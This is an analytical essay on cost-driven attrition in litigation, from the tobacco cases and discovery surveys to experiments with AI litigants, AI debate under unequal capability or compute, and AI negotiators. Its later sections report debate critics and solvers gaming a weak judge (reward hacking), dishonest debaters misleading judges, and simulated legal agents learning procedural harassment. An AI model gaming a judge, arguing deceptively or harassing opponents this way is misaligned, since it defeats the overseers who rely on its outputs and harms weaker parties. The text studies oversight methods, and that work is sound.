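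The memo is also a little misleading about how the tactic worked. The companies took nearly three times as many days of testimony as the plaintiffs did and paid their own lawyers for each one, so they probably spent more than their opponents. They won because, unlike a law firm, they could afford to repeatedly spend more on a case than it was worth.

### Two judges, two answers

Haines wanted to keep her lawyers, and she asked the judge to limit the companies' discovery and expert witnesses so that her side could afford to reach a trial. She didn't ask him to make her lawyers match the companies' spending. Without those limits, she argued, the plaintiff in a tobacco case would always run out of resources first.

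Lechner refused to let the firm withdraw, although his order did not make the case any cheaper. The firm had added up the cost of eight cases without saying how much it had spent on this one, and he thought much of the work had already been done in the earlier cases. He also wrote that if Jordan's memo reflected the companies' attitude, that attitude was "intolerable".

A state judge had decided the same question the other way less than three weeks earlier, in the Smith case. He let Budd Larner and a second firm withdraw because they would probably lose money even if they won. The firms had offered to give up any claim to repayment, so a new lawyer could have used their years of research and kept the whole fee. The head of a national clearinghouse for tobacco litigation still could not find anyone willing to take the case. The family appealed, and Stern took the failed search as a clear sign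 that losing these lawyers would harm the family's case.

### What weakened the strategy

The three New Jersey firms had pooled their money, but it wasn't enough. In 1994 about sixty firms joined together in a case called Castano and agreed to contribute $100,000 each per year. That came to about $6 million a year, roughly what the New Jersey firms had spent in a decade. The Castano group tried to bring one suit for all the addicted smokers in the country. An appeals court rejected the nationwide class in 1996, but the group had enough money to start again with separate suits in individual states.

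State governments were even harder to exhaust. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. Many hired private firms on contingency fees, so they could fight for years without paying lawyers by the hour. Four states settled separately in 1997 and 1998, and in November 1998 the other 46 settled for about $206 billion over 25 years.

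The states had advantages besides money. The companies' favourite defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was weaker against a state, and damaging company documents became public in the same years. But the size of the claims must also have mattered. Spending $3.5 million makes a $400,000 case hopeless but is a minor expense in a case worth billions, so a defendant can't make such a large claim uneconomic by asking for another 200 days of testimony.

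The smokers themselves gained less, because the settlement money went to the states. People like Haines could still bring their own suits, at their own lawyers' expense. Galanter hoped that one-shotters would organise, but here the party with enough resources for the contest was a government seeking to recover its own losses.

### Class actions and outside funders

A class action can make small claims affordable by proving their common facts once. If the shared evidence costs $3 million and there are 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, no single claimant could afford it, but together they would pay $3,000 each. Florida smokers benefited from a version of this. The state's supreme court broke up their class action in 2006 but let the members reuse several of the jury's findings against the tobacco companies in their own suits, and thousands of them sued. The industry had once refused to settle any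 such case, but in 2015 three companies agreed to pay $100 million to settle about 400 of them.

A class action can also help the defendant. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, proposed to pay a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years into a fund for smokers. The deal would have ended all present and future claims against the company, according to Business Insurance's *Court Rejects Class in Liggett Lawsuit* (1997). The judge preliminarily approved it, then withdrew the approval after a Supreme Court decision on a similar settlement. Liggett sought another such deal in Alabama. There it wanted a class that nobody could leave, according to a brief by the advocacy group Trial Lawyers for Public Justice. A smoker who had not yet fallen ill could have lost the right to sue without ever hiring a lawyer.

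Outside investors, called litigation funders, can also pay some or all of the costs of a case in return for part of the winnings. They usually get nothing if the case fails. In England, 555 people who had run local post offices used a funder to sue the Post Office, which had blamed them for apparent losses caused by faults in its computer system. The Post Office settled in 2019 for £57.75 million. Lawyers and funders took about £46 million, which left around £21,000 for each claimant, many of whom had lost their businesses or homes. The government later set up a scheme to pay them more. The funding was very expensive, but the claimants probably could not have sued without it.

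A funder may also disagree with the client about when to end a case. The food distributor Sysco borrowed from the funder Burford against its price-fixing claims, and Burford then went to arbitration to block settlements it considered too low. Sysco is a large company, and an individual who depends entirely on a funder would have even less power to object.

A litigation funder would not have financed Haines's case either. Funders look for claims worth several times the cost of litigating them, and her costs seemed likely to be several times the value of her claim. Funding helps people who have valuable claims but no cash, and class actions help when many people have nearly the same claim. A single claim that is expensive to prove and modest in value still has no obvious source of money.

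### What an ordinary federal case costs

The tobacco cases show that attrition can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Two surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, give a better idea of normal spending. Both asked each lawyer about a particular case that had recently ended.

*Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change* (Willging, Shapard and colleagues, 1997) surveyed 2,000 lawyers in 1,000 cases, of whom 1,178 replied. It excluded kinds of case that rarely have any discovery and cases that ended within 60 days. *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) repeated many of the questions for cases that closed in late 2008, and about 47 percent of the lawyers invited replied. The 2009 figures below cover cases with at least some discovery. The "stakes" are the gap between the best and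 worst results that the lawyer thought likely for the client.

| | 1997, both sides | 2009, plaintiffs | 2009, defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of the case | about $13,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Discovery as a share of that cost, median | about 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Discovery as a share of the stakes, median | 3% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Discovery as a share of the stakes, 95th percentile | 32% | 25% | 30.5% |

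In a typical case, discovery cost very little compared with what was at stake. Willging and colleagues found that about 40 percent of lawyers reported some unnecessary discovery expense, but that this expense made up only about 4 percent of all litigation costs.

Lee and Willging also asked lawyers whether the cost of discovery had affected settlement. Even among those whose cases settled, the most common answer was that it had no effect, but 36 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers and 40 percent of defendants' lawyers said it had made a settlement more likely or had caused one. These figures don't measure attrition, because two equal parties may also settle to save money.

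Clients who cared about more than the money at stake spent more. The median cost for defendants was $33,360 when they were mainly concerned with something else, such as a precedent, their reputation or future lawsuits, and $20,000 when they had little or no such concern. Galanter's car manufacturer would fit this pattern. But the pattern is not specific to repeat players, because the difference was larger for plaintiffs ($40,000 compared with $10,000) and some of these clients wanted a court order instead of damages.

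These figures are old, and nobody seems to have replaced them. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) asked similar questions about cases that ended in late 2018. Only 91 lawyers replied, too few to support any conclusion.

### Where "50 to 90 percent" comes from

People who want to restrict discovery often say that it accounts for between 50 and 90 percent of the cost of a lawsuit. A well-known version of this claim appears in *The Centre Cannot Hold*, which Beisner, a corporate defence lawyer, wrote for an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce around 2010. His footnote cites three sources.

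Beisner's 50 percent figure comes from the 1997 survey, which found that discovery made up half the cost of a case. The same survey put the median cost at $13,000 and discovery at 3 percent of the stakes, and neither figure suggests a crisis. The 90 percent figure comes from a 1999 newsletter of the federal courts, which put discovery at half the cost of an average case and "up to 90 percent" where the parties use it actively. That is a maximum for cases with heavy discovery, and the sentence Beisner quotes gives no method of measurement. His remaining source, a 1995 congressional report, gives a figure of 80 percent for securities fraud cases.

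The range therefore runs from the middle of one group of cases to the extreme of another. By the time Beisner wrote, the 2009 survey had also found medians of only 20 and 27 percent.

Lawyers seem to believe the higher figures. In an opinion survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, the median guess was that discovery takes 70 percent of the cost of a case that never reaches trial. McKenna and Wiggins warn that lawyers asked about litigation in general may repeat common beliefs that don't match their own experience. This may explain why Lee and Willging got much lower answers when they asked about one real case. The same caution applies to the ABA survey's finding that 83 percent of lawyers think cost forces cases to settle that should not settle on their merits.

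In *Pro-Business and Anti-Efficiency*, Richards and Eisenkraft (2013) rely on the 2009 survey to dismiss complaints about cost as corporate propaganda. Both represent plaintiffs, so they have an interest in this argument too. They are right that the evidence for a crisis leaned heavily on a few giant companies. The RAND study of electronic documents covered 57 large cases at eight companies. But they also conclude that judges can deal with the exceptional cases one at a time, and the tobacco suits give some reason to doubt that.

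Discovery's share of the cost is a poor measure of attrition. Few companies will give up a good case because discovery takes 90 percent of a $5,000 bill, but a small law firm may have to if it takes 20 percent of a $3 million bill.

### What a median can miss

A few cases cost far more than the median. In 2009 one plaintiffs' lawyer in twenty reported costs of $280,000 or more, and one defendants' lawyer in twenty reported at least $300,000. If attrition decided 2 percent of cases, the median would not show it, but in a court system with 100,000 cases a year that would be 2,000 cases. McKenna and Wiggins report that heavy discovery was especially common in product liability, patent and franchise cases. The smokers' suits were product liability cases, and the disputes involving Macaulay's car dealers were franchise cases. Some research deliberately left out the largest disputes, including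 one major study of "ordinary" litigation that excluded 37 federal "mega" cases.

A case that ends through attrition can look cheap. If a lawyer working alone sues a tobacco company, receives notice of 200 days of depositions and drops the case after spending $8,000, it would count in a survey as an inexpensive case with little discovery. Some of the nine California suits might have lowered the median if they had been in such a survey.

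The surveys also compare costs with the stakes, not with what the client can afford. In 2009, the median stakes for plaintiffs were $160,000, and $15,000 is about 9 percent of that. That is reasonable for a company, but an employee who has just lost a job may have neither $15,000 nor a claim large enough to attract a lawyer on contingency.

A survey of lawyers in closed cases misses the people whom cost affects most, those who failed to find a lawyer or never filed a claim. The Smith family nearly ended up in that position even though two firms had already done years of work for them. Someone with the same claim and no lawyer to begin with would not have appeared in any court file.

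The surveys are good evidence that most federal lawsuits are not wars of attrition, and that discovery is usually proportionate to the dispute. They can't show that attrition is rare among the claims people would have liked to bring. To find that out, researchers would need to start from injuries or broken contracts rather than court files, and trace what happened to each one.

### AI agents that litigate

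A simulation can record every threat and all spending, even in cases that end early. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a lawsuit between two AI agents under simplified rules of procedure written as code. Each turn, an agent chooses one of 13 moves, such as asking for documents, filing a motion, requesting a penalty or offering to settle. A simulated judge, who can be strict or permissive, rules partly at random. The game ends when the parties settle, one of them runs out of money or time is up.

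Badhe compared four kinds of agent. One followed fixed rules, and another used the language model GPT-4o to choose its moves. A hybrid learned which general tactic to use, such as delay, and used GPT-4o to choose the exact move. The fourth learned by trial and error over 300 practice games against the fixed-rule agent. Each agent received a pressure score. More than a third of this score depended on how much the agent made its opponent spend relative to its own spending, and most of the rest depended on delay and on seeking settlements with a weak case.

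| Agent | Win rate (a settlement counts as half) | Average pressure score as plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | 74% | 1.3 |
| Hybrid | 57% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 15.8 |
| Fixed rules | 25% | 40.0 |

The agents found ways to wear down an opponent within the rules, but those that applied the most pressure won the least. In one game, an agent repeatedly asked for a moderate number of documents, always too few to bring a penalty, and made settlement offers between requests. This is close to what Jordan described, on a small scale.

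Badhe's results don't show that imposing costs on an opponent is ineffective. The score divides the opponent's costs by the agent's own, so an agent that does very little can score highly just because its own costs are low. The ranking of the agents is also uncertain. When Badhe ranked them from matches between every pair, the trial-and-error agent fell almost to the bottom, level with the fixed rules. Its training also rewarded it directly for raising the opponent's burden, so it is not surprising that it learned to do so.

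In the published figures, the average pressure score was 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to punish and 25.7 when most inclined. This doesn't support Badhe's claim that stricter penalties reliably reduced the scores. If anything, it fits the experience of real judges, who struggle to punish steps that the rules allow.

Badhe acknowledges that the simulation has not been checked against real cases. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current models, and the experiments did not make one side richer than the other. LegalSim shows that software can discover procedural harassment without anyone describing it, but it does not show whether a rich litigant using such software would beat a poor one with a better case.

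### When drafting costs almost nothing

People without lawyers have filed many more federal cases since AI tools became common, but they haven't won many more. Counts of filings and outcomes don't include what defendants spent to respond, which may be $5,000 even for a successful motion to dismiss.

Whether AI makes attrition worse depends on which costs it reduces. Suppose a document request costs $400 to write and $25,000 to answer, and that 73 percent of the cost of answering is for reading, as in the RAND study. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $20 and the cost of reading by four fifths, the cost of answering falls to $10,400. The answering party saves money if its opponent still sends one request. But if the opponent sends three, the answering party pays $31,200, more than the $25,000 it paid for one request before AI, while the opponent spends only $60. Limits on the number of requests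 therefore matter more as writing them becomes cheaper.

Checking an argument can also cost more than producing it. In a 2025 case against the insurer State Farm, the policyholder's lawyers filed a ten-page brief written partly with AI. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong, and some of the cases did not exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. He ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,000 towards the insurer's costs. The side with fewer resources had made the insurer pay for the checking, apparently by accident, and the penalty more or less reversed that. A penalty works less well against a self-represented person who has no money to pay it.

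AI may help a small firm more than a large one with some of the work. Reading the 600,000 documents from Reynolds at one minute each would take 10,000 hours. Software could now do most of the first reading, which a large company already had the staff to do. But a repeat player can build a system once and use it in thousands of cases, drawing on its own past briefs and settlements.

Other costs don't depend on text. The New Jersey firms spent a thousand days on depositions, about 600 of them preparing and 400 sitting in a room while witnesses answered questions. If AI had halved the preparation, the total would have fallen to about 700 days. That saving probably wouldn't have been enough to make a $400,000 verdict worth pursuing.

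## What happens when AI debaters or negotiators are unequal

A debate can be unequal in several ways. Both debaters may know far more than the judge, as two experienced lawyers know more than a jury. One debater may be a more capable model than the other. Equally capable debaters may still be unequal if one has more compute to prepare its arguments or has information that its opponent lacks. Differences in capability and in resources both matter here, because a rich litigant can hire better lawyers than a poor one and pay for more of their time.

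Most debate experiments test only the gap between the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2025 that much of this work had used debaters that differed only in who spoke first. A debate between two copies of one model on equal terms can show whether debate helps a weak judge, but not whether an honest debater could hold out against a stronger opponent.

### Debaters stronger than the judge

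In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in four games. They call the supervisor the "Guard" and the model trying to get past it the "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it, so the two are plainly opponents. In the debate game, by contrast, the Guard is the judge, and one Houdini model plays both debaters, including the one defending the right answer.

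Thirteen models played the debate game, using 20 questions from each of four question sets. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge decided from the transcript. Each model received separate ratings as a debater and as a judge, similar to chess Elo ratings. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, a model's judge rating rose with its general ability, but its debater rating hardly changed. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on the fourth both ratings were mostly flat.

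Engels and his colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because debate is adversarial. A more capable model is better at both lying and refuting lies, and the two effects roughly cancel out. This is encouraging for a judge who listens to two equally capable debaters. But in these games the liar never improved without its opponent improving too, so this doesn't rule out an advantage for a liar that is more capable than its opponent.

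They also estimated that if the supervised model were 400 Elo points more capable than the supervisor, supervision would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and at most 13.5 percent of the time in the other games. A judge choosing between two answers by coin toss would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent is not much protection. The debate estimate also goes beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in that game were only 274 points apart.

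The result for judges agrees with earlier work. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that stronger judges were more accurate regardless of the debaters' skill, and that stronger debaters made judges more accurate.

But debate won't necessarily help, even when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one copy of a model proposed a solution to a problem and argued for it, while another copy acted as a critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, it also judged solutions after hearing only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. The score in the last column averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything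 scores badly.

| Debaters and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
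| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be chance. In the programming tasks, the debater with the largest lead over its judge brought no benefit, while one with a smaller lead brought a 14-point gain. Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must also be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judge also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

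The critics in this experiment were not told to lie and were free to agree with the proposer. Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. A dishonest critic that was equally far ahead of the judge in capability could use that advantage to discredit correct solutions, and a judge that had stopped checking would be unlikely to notice. The experiment therefore shows how a judge can benefit from a more capable critic, but it did not measure how much harm such a critic could do.

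In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned one debater to defend a false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. A total of 507 people acted as judges across all the experiments with human participants, and each gave an answer before and after the debate.

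In the main comparison, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time, did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. The AI judges started with far more knowledge than the people did, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it.

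Even when the debaters were evenly matched, human judges reached the wrong verdict 42 percent of the time. The honest side's margin was small, so a dishonest debater might need only a slight advantage to win more often than the honest one.

One group method, a weighted vote, raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but none of the methods significantly helped AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more varied panels, so a larger panel may protect the honest side only if its members don't all think alike.

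### Learning to exploit the judge

The models in those experiments had no special training in debate. If developers train debaters by rewarding them for winning, the debaters may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of arguing better. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate makes this problem better or worse. They trained one model as both a solver, which answered competition-style maths problems, and a critic, which argued that a solution was wrong. A weaker model, which was not trained during the experiment, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of judgments in its favour, and the critic received the rest. For comparison, they also trained a solver with no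 critic, and another using the true answers instead of a judge.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points. Its larger effect came later in training, when it kept accuracy near the peak for much longer. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the solver was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Staying near the peak for longer matters because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

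These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Since the solver got most problems right, the critic must have been winning mainly by discrediting correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic still learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

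The critic won because it could write as much as it liked for a judge with a known weakness, not because it was more capable, since the critic and the solver were the same model. A dishonest debater with more compute than its opponent could search for such weaknesses more thoroughly. A word limit, like a court's cap on written questions, removes one way of using that advantage, but a debater can still try out as many 150-word objections as its compute allows before submitting one.

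The 150-word limit also hurts honest debaters, since some real errors take longer to explain. Letting the solver reply to the critic is another partial remedy for weak judges. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver learned to exploit an even weaker judge faster, but that the chance to reply made up for this.

### When one debater is more persuasive

Some experiments match debaters of different skill, but they usually don't measure how the difference affects whether the correct answer wins. For *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for 35 debating strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal, and had the same model follow all of them. In each debate, two debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. After each tournament,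 the researchers discarded the less successful half of the strategies in most families and had a model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

Better strategies led to more accurate verdicts. In one set of runs, the correlation between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.892. But Reedi and colleagues measured accuracy only when both debaters used the same strategy. When different strategies met, each defended both answers in turn, and the researchers averaged the results. This is a fair way to find the more persuasive strategy, but it doesn't show how often that strategy won when defending the wrong answer.

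The ratings still allow a rough estimate of how often the judge would be right when the stronger debater defends a wrong answer. In one run, the rational strategies reached an average rating above 750, while a group of deliberately inept ones stayed below 300. Under the usual Elo formula, a 450-point lead means winning about 93 percent of debates. A strategy that defends right and wrong answers equally often can win 93 percent overall only if it wins at least 86 percent of the debates in which it is wrong, so the judge would be right in at most 14 percent of those debates.

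This is an extreme mismatch, and the figure comes from ratings rather than a count of verdicts. But it shows that a judge who does better as both debaters improve can still be nearly helpless when only one of them is skilled. The kind of skill may matter too, since rational strategies led for most of the run but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

An honest debater may have an advantage that doesn't depend on resources. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated each other on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers first asked each model the same questions several times to find the position it consistently took. Models were more persuasive when they defended that position than when they argued against it.

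If a model's beliefs are mostly true, this advantage should help whichever side is right. But a model arguing for a false belief would have the same advantage. The experiment couldn't measure the judge's accuracy because these questions had no correct answers. Puzzlingly, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against a debater's beliefs as better written, particularly for clarity and relevance. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, since it could answer its opponent and have the last word.

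### Stronger models get better deals

Researchers have tested mismatched models much more directly in negotiation. The test closest to a real market is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of its employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once the bargaining began. In two of the four versions of the market, a lottery like those in the eviction experiments determined whether a person's agent used Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

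For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

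The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. An injured driver with a weaker agent might also not notice that they had settled for too little, because few people know what a better negotiator would have obtained.

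Other experiments also found that stronger models get better terms, with some exceptions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and homes. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers, compared with only 2.6 points across buyers when it was the seller. Within one family of models, larger versions generally got better deals in both roles.

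In these games, only the seller knew the wholesale cost. This may partly explain why the seller's model mattered more, since a capable seller could make better use of the information. If so, the 14.9 points reflect a gap in information as well as in ability. The strongest bargainer also didn't always earn the most, as OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but completed fewer deals than most of the other models.

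In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six leading models from late 2025. In the main game, an item was worth 40 units to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and each pair of models played 20 times in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents both as a buyer and as a seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scored close to GPT-4.1 on general tests, so such tests don't always predict which models will bargain well.

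When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the first offer strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of about 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Some of a model's success may therefore come from opening with an ambitious price, which doesn't require much intelligence or compute.

Ability may matter less when the models come from different companies. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company bargained, swapping their roles changed the division of the gains by about 17 percentage points. But Alibaba's strongest model, though highly capable, kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

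Greater ability reliably increased the total gains and prevented serious mistakes. Of the negotiations between the weakest models, 19.2 percent ended in a contract that lost money for one side, while the strongest models never agreed to such a contract.

Patience affected the division of gains far more than the choice of model did. The instructions stated how much value each side would lose through delay, and this accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment could explain. A litigant who can afford to wait has the same kind of advantage in settling a lawsuit. The AI agents needed no money, though, because their instructions could tell them to act as if they could wait.

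These negotiation results are weaker evidence about truth than debate results would be, because a negotiation has no correct price for a judge to find. In the game with values of 40 and 60, a price of 42 is no more correct than a price of 58. Supporters of AI debate hope that having the facts on its side makes an honest debater's job easier. A negotiator has no such advantage, so differences in skill should matter more in negotiation.

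The negotiation results do apply to settlement. The injured driver's claim could reasonably settle for anything between $5,000 and $55,000, and a better agent might move the figure a long way within that range. The driver could then lose a lot of money even if any judge would decide the case correctly.

### The missing experiment

No published debate experiment seems to give one side more compute, hold the other's fixed, and measure how often the judge is right. Liang and Xu varied how much effort models put into reasoning, but their models were bargaining over contracts. LegalSim, a simulated lawsuit, didn't give either side more money. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues had models produce several attempts and kept the best, as a substitute for training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic further added little. Because a critic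 may be right or wrong in any given debate, this doesn't show what would happen if only the dishonest side improved.

The nearest test is in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used factual claims about COVID-19. In an additional experiment with AI judges, they compared stronger and weaker models as advisers. Debate gave steadier results than a single adviser, but the results still depended on the models' strength and on which one went first. This experiment varied the models rather than the compute available to one of them.

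The main part of the same study, with 68 human judges, tested the extremes. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. A single adviser is like a debater whose opponent has no resources. The accuracy figures below for single advisers combine Rahman and colleagues' results for judges who began with the right answer and those who began with the wrong one.

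| Who argued | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the side with the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Both sides | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Only the side with the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges were more than 46 percentage points more accurate when only the honest side could speak than when only the dishonest side could. If both sides could speak but one had more compute, accuracy would probably fall between those two levels. If it stayed close to 70 percent whichever side had more compute, debate would be protecting the honest side well. If it fell towards 37 percent when the dishonest side had more, an honest debater with less compute would help the judges little more than having no honest debater at all.

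To test the effect of unequal compute, researchers could use the same model for both debaters and give one more compute, keeping the judge and questions the same throughout. The questions would need known answers, and each debater would defend a different one. Compute could mean the number of words of private reasoning allowed before each turn, or the number of drafts from which a debater picks its best. The judge would always read arguments of the same length, because otherwise a result might only reflect the judge's preference for long answers. Researchers would also run each debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time.

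The most important step is to swap which side gets the extra compute. For each question, the honest debater would have the larger budget in one debate and the dishonest debater in another. The effect of resources is then

swing = accuracy when the honest side has more − accuracy when the dishonest side has more

If judges were right 80 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second, the swing would be 20 points. Averaging the two would give 70 percent and hide the effect, as in tournaments that average over both answers. A swing near zero would mean that extra compute made little difference to who won, but not that the judge was accurate, so researchers would have to report both accuracy figures as well as the swing.

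Experiments should vary the size of the budgets as well as their ratio. In the basic contest formula for lawsuits, only the ratio matters, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the honest side needs only a minimum budget, however much its opponent has. An experiment could give the honest side 1,000 words of reasoning against its opponent's 4,000, then 20,000 against 80,000. If only the ratio matters, the judge should be equally accurate in both cases. If the honest side needs a minimum between 1,000 and 20,000 words, the judge should be much more accurate in the second.

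This would not be a large study by current standards. About 330 debates in each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference between 65 and 75 percent accuracy, while Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges in their 2026 experiments. The same design could test the effect of unequal information by keeping the budgets equal and giving one debater a document its opponent can't see. It could also test the effect of unequal ability by using two different models and swapping which one defends the right answer.

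The hardest part may be finding a debater that lies as well as it can. Developers train most models to be truthful, and models seem to argue less persuasively against their own beliefs. If extra compute did little to help such a model lie, it might still help a debater trained to win even by lying. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with debaters trained that way. The word limits in the maths experiment suggest that they would also have to watch for tricks that work on the judge regardless of the question.
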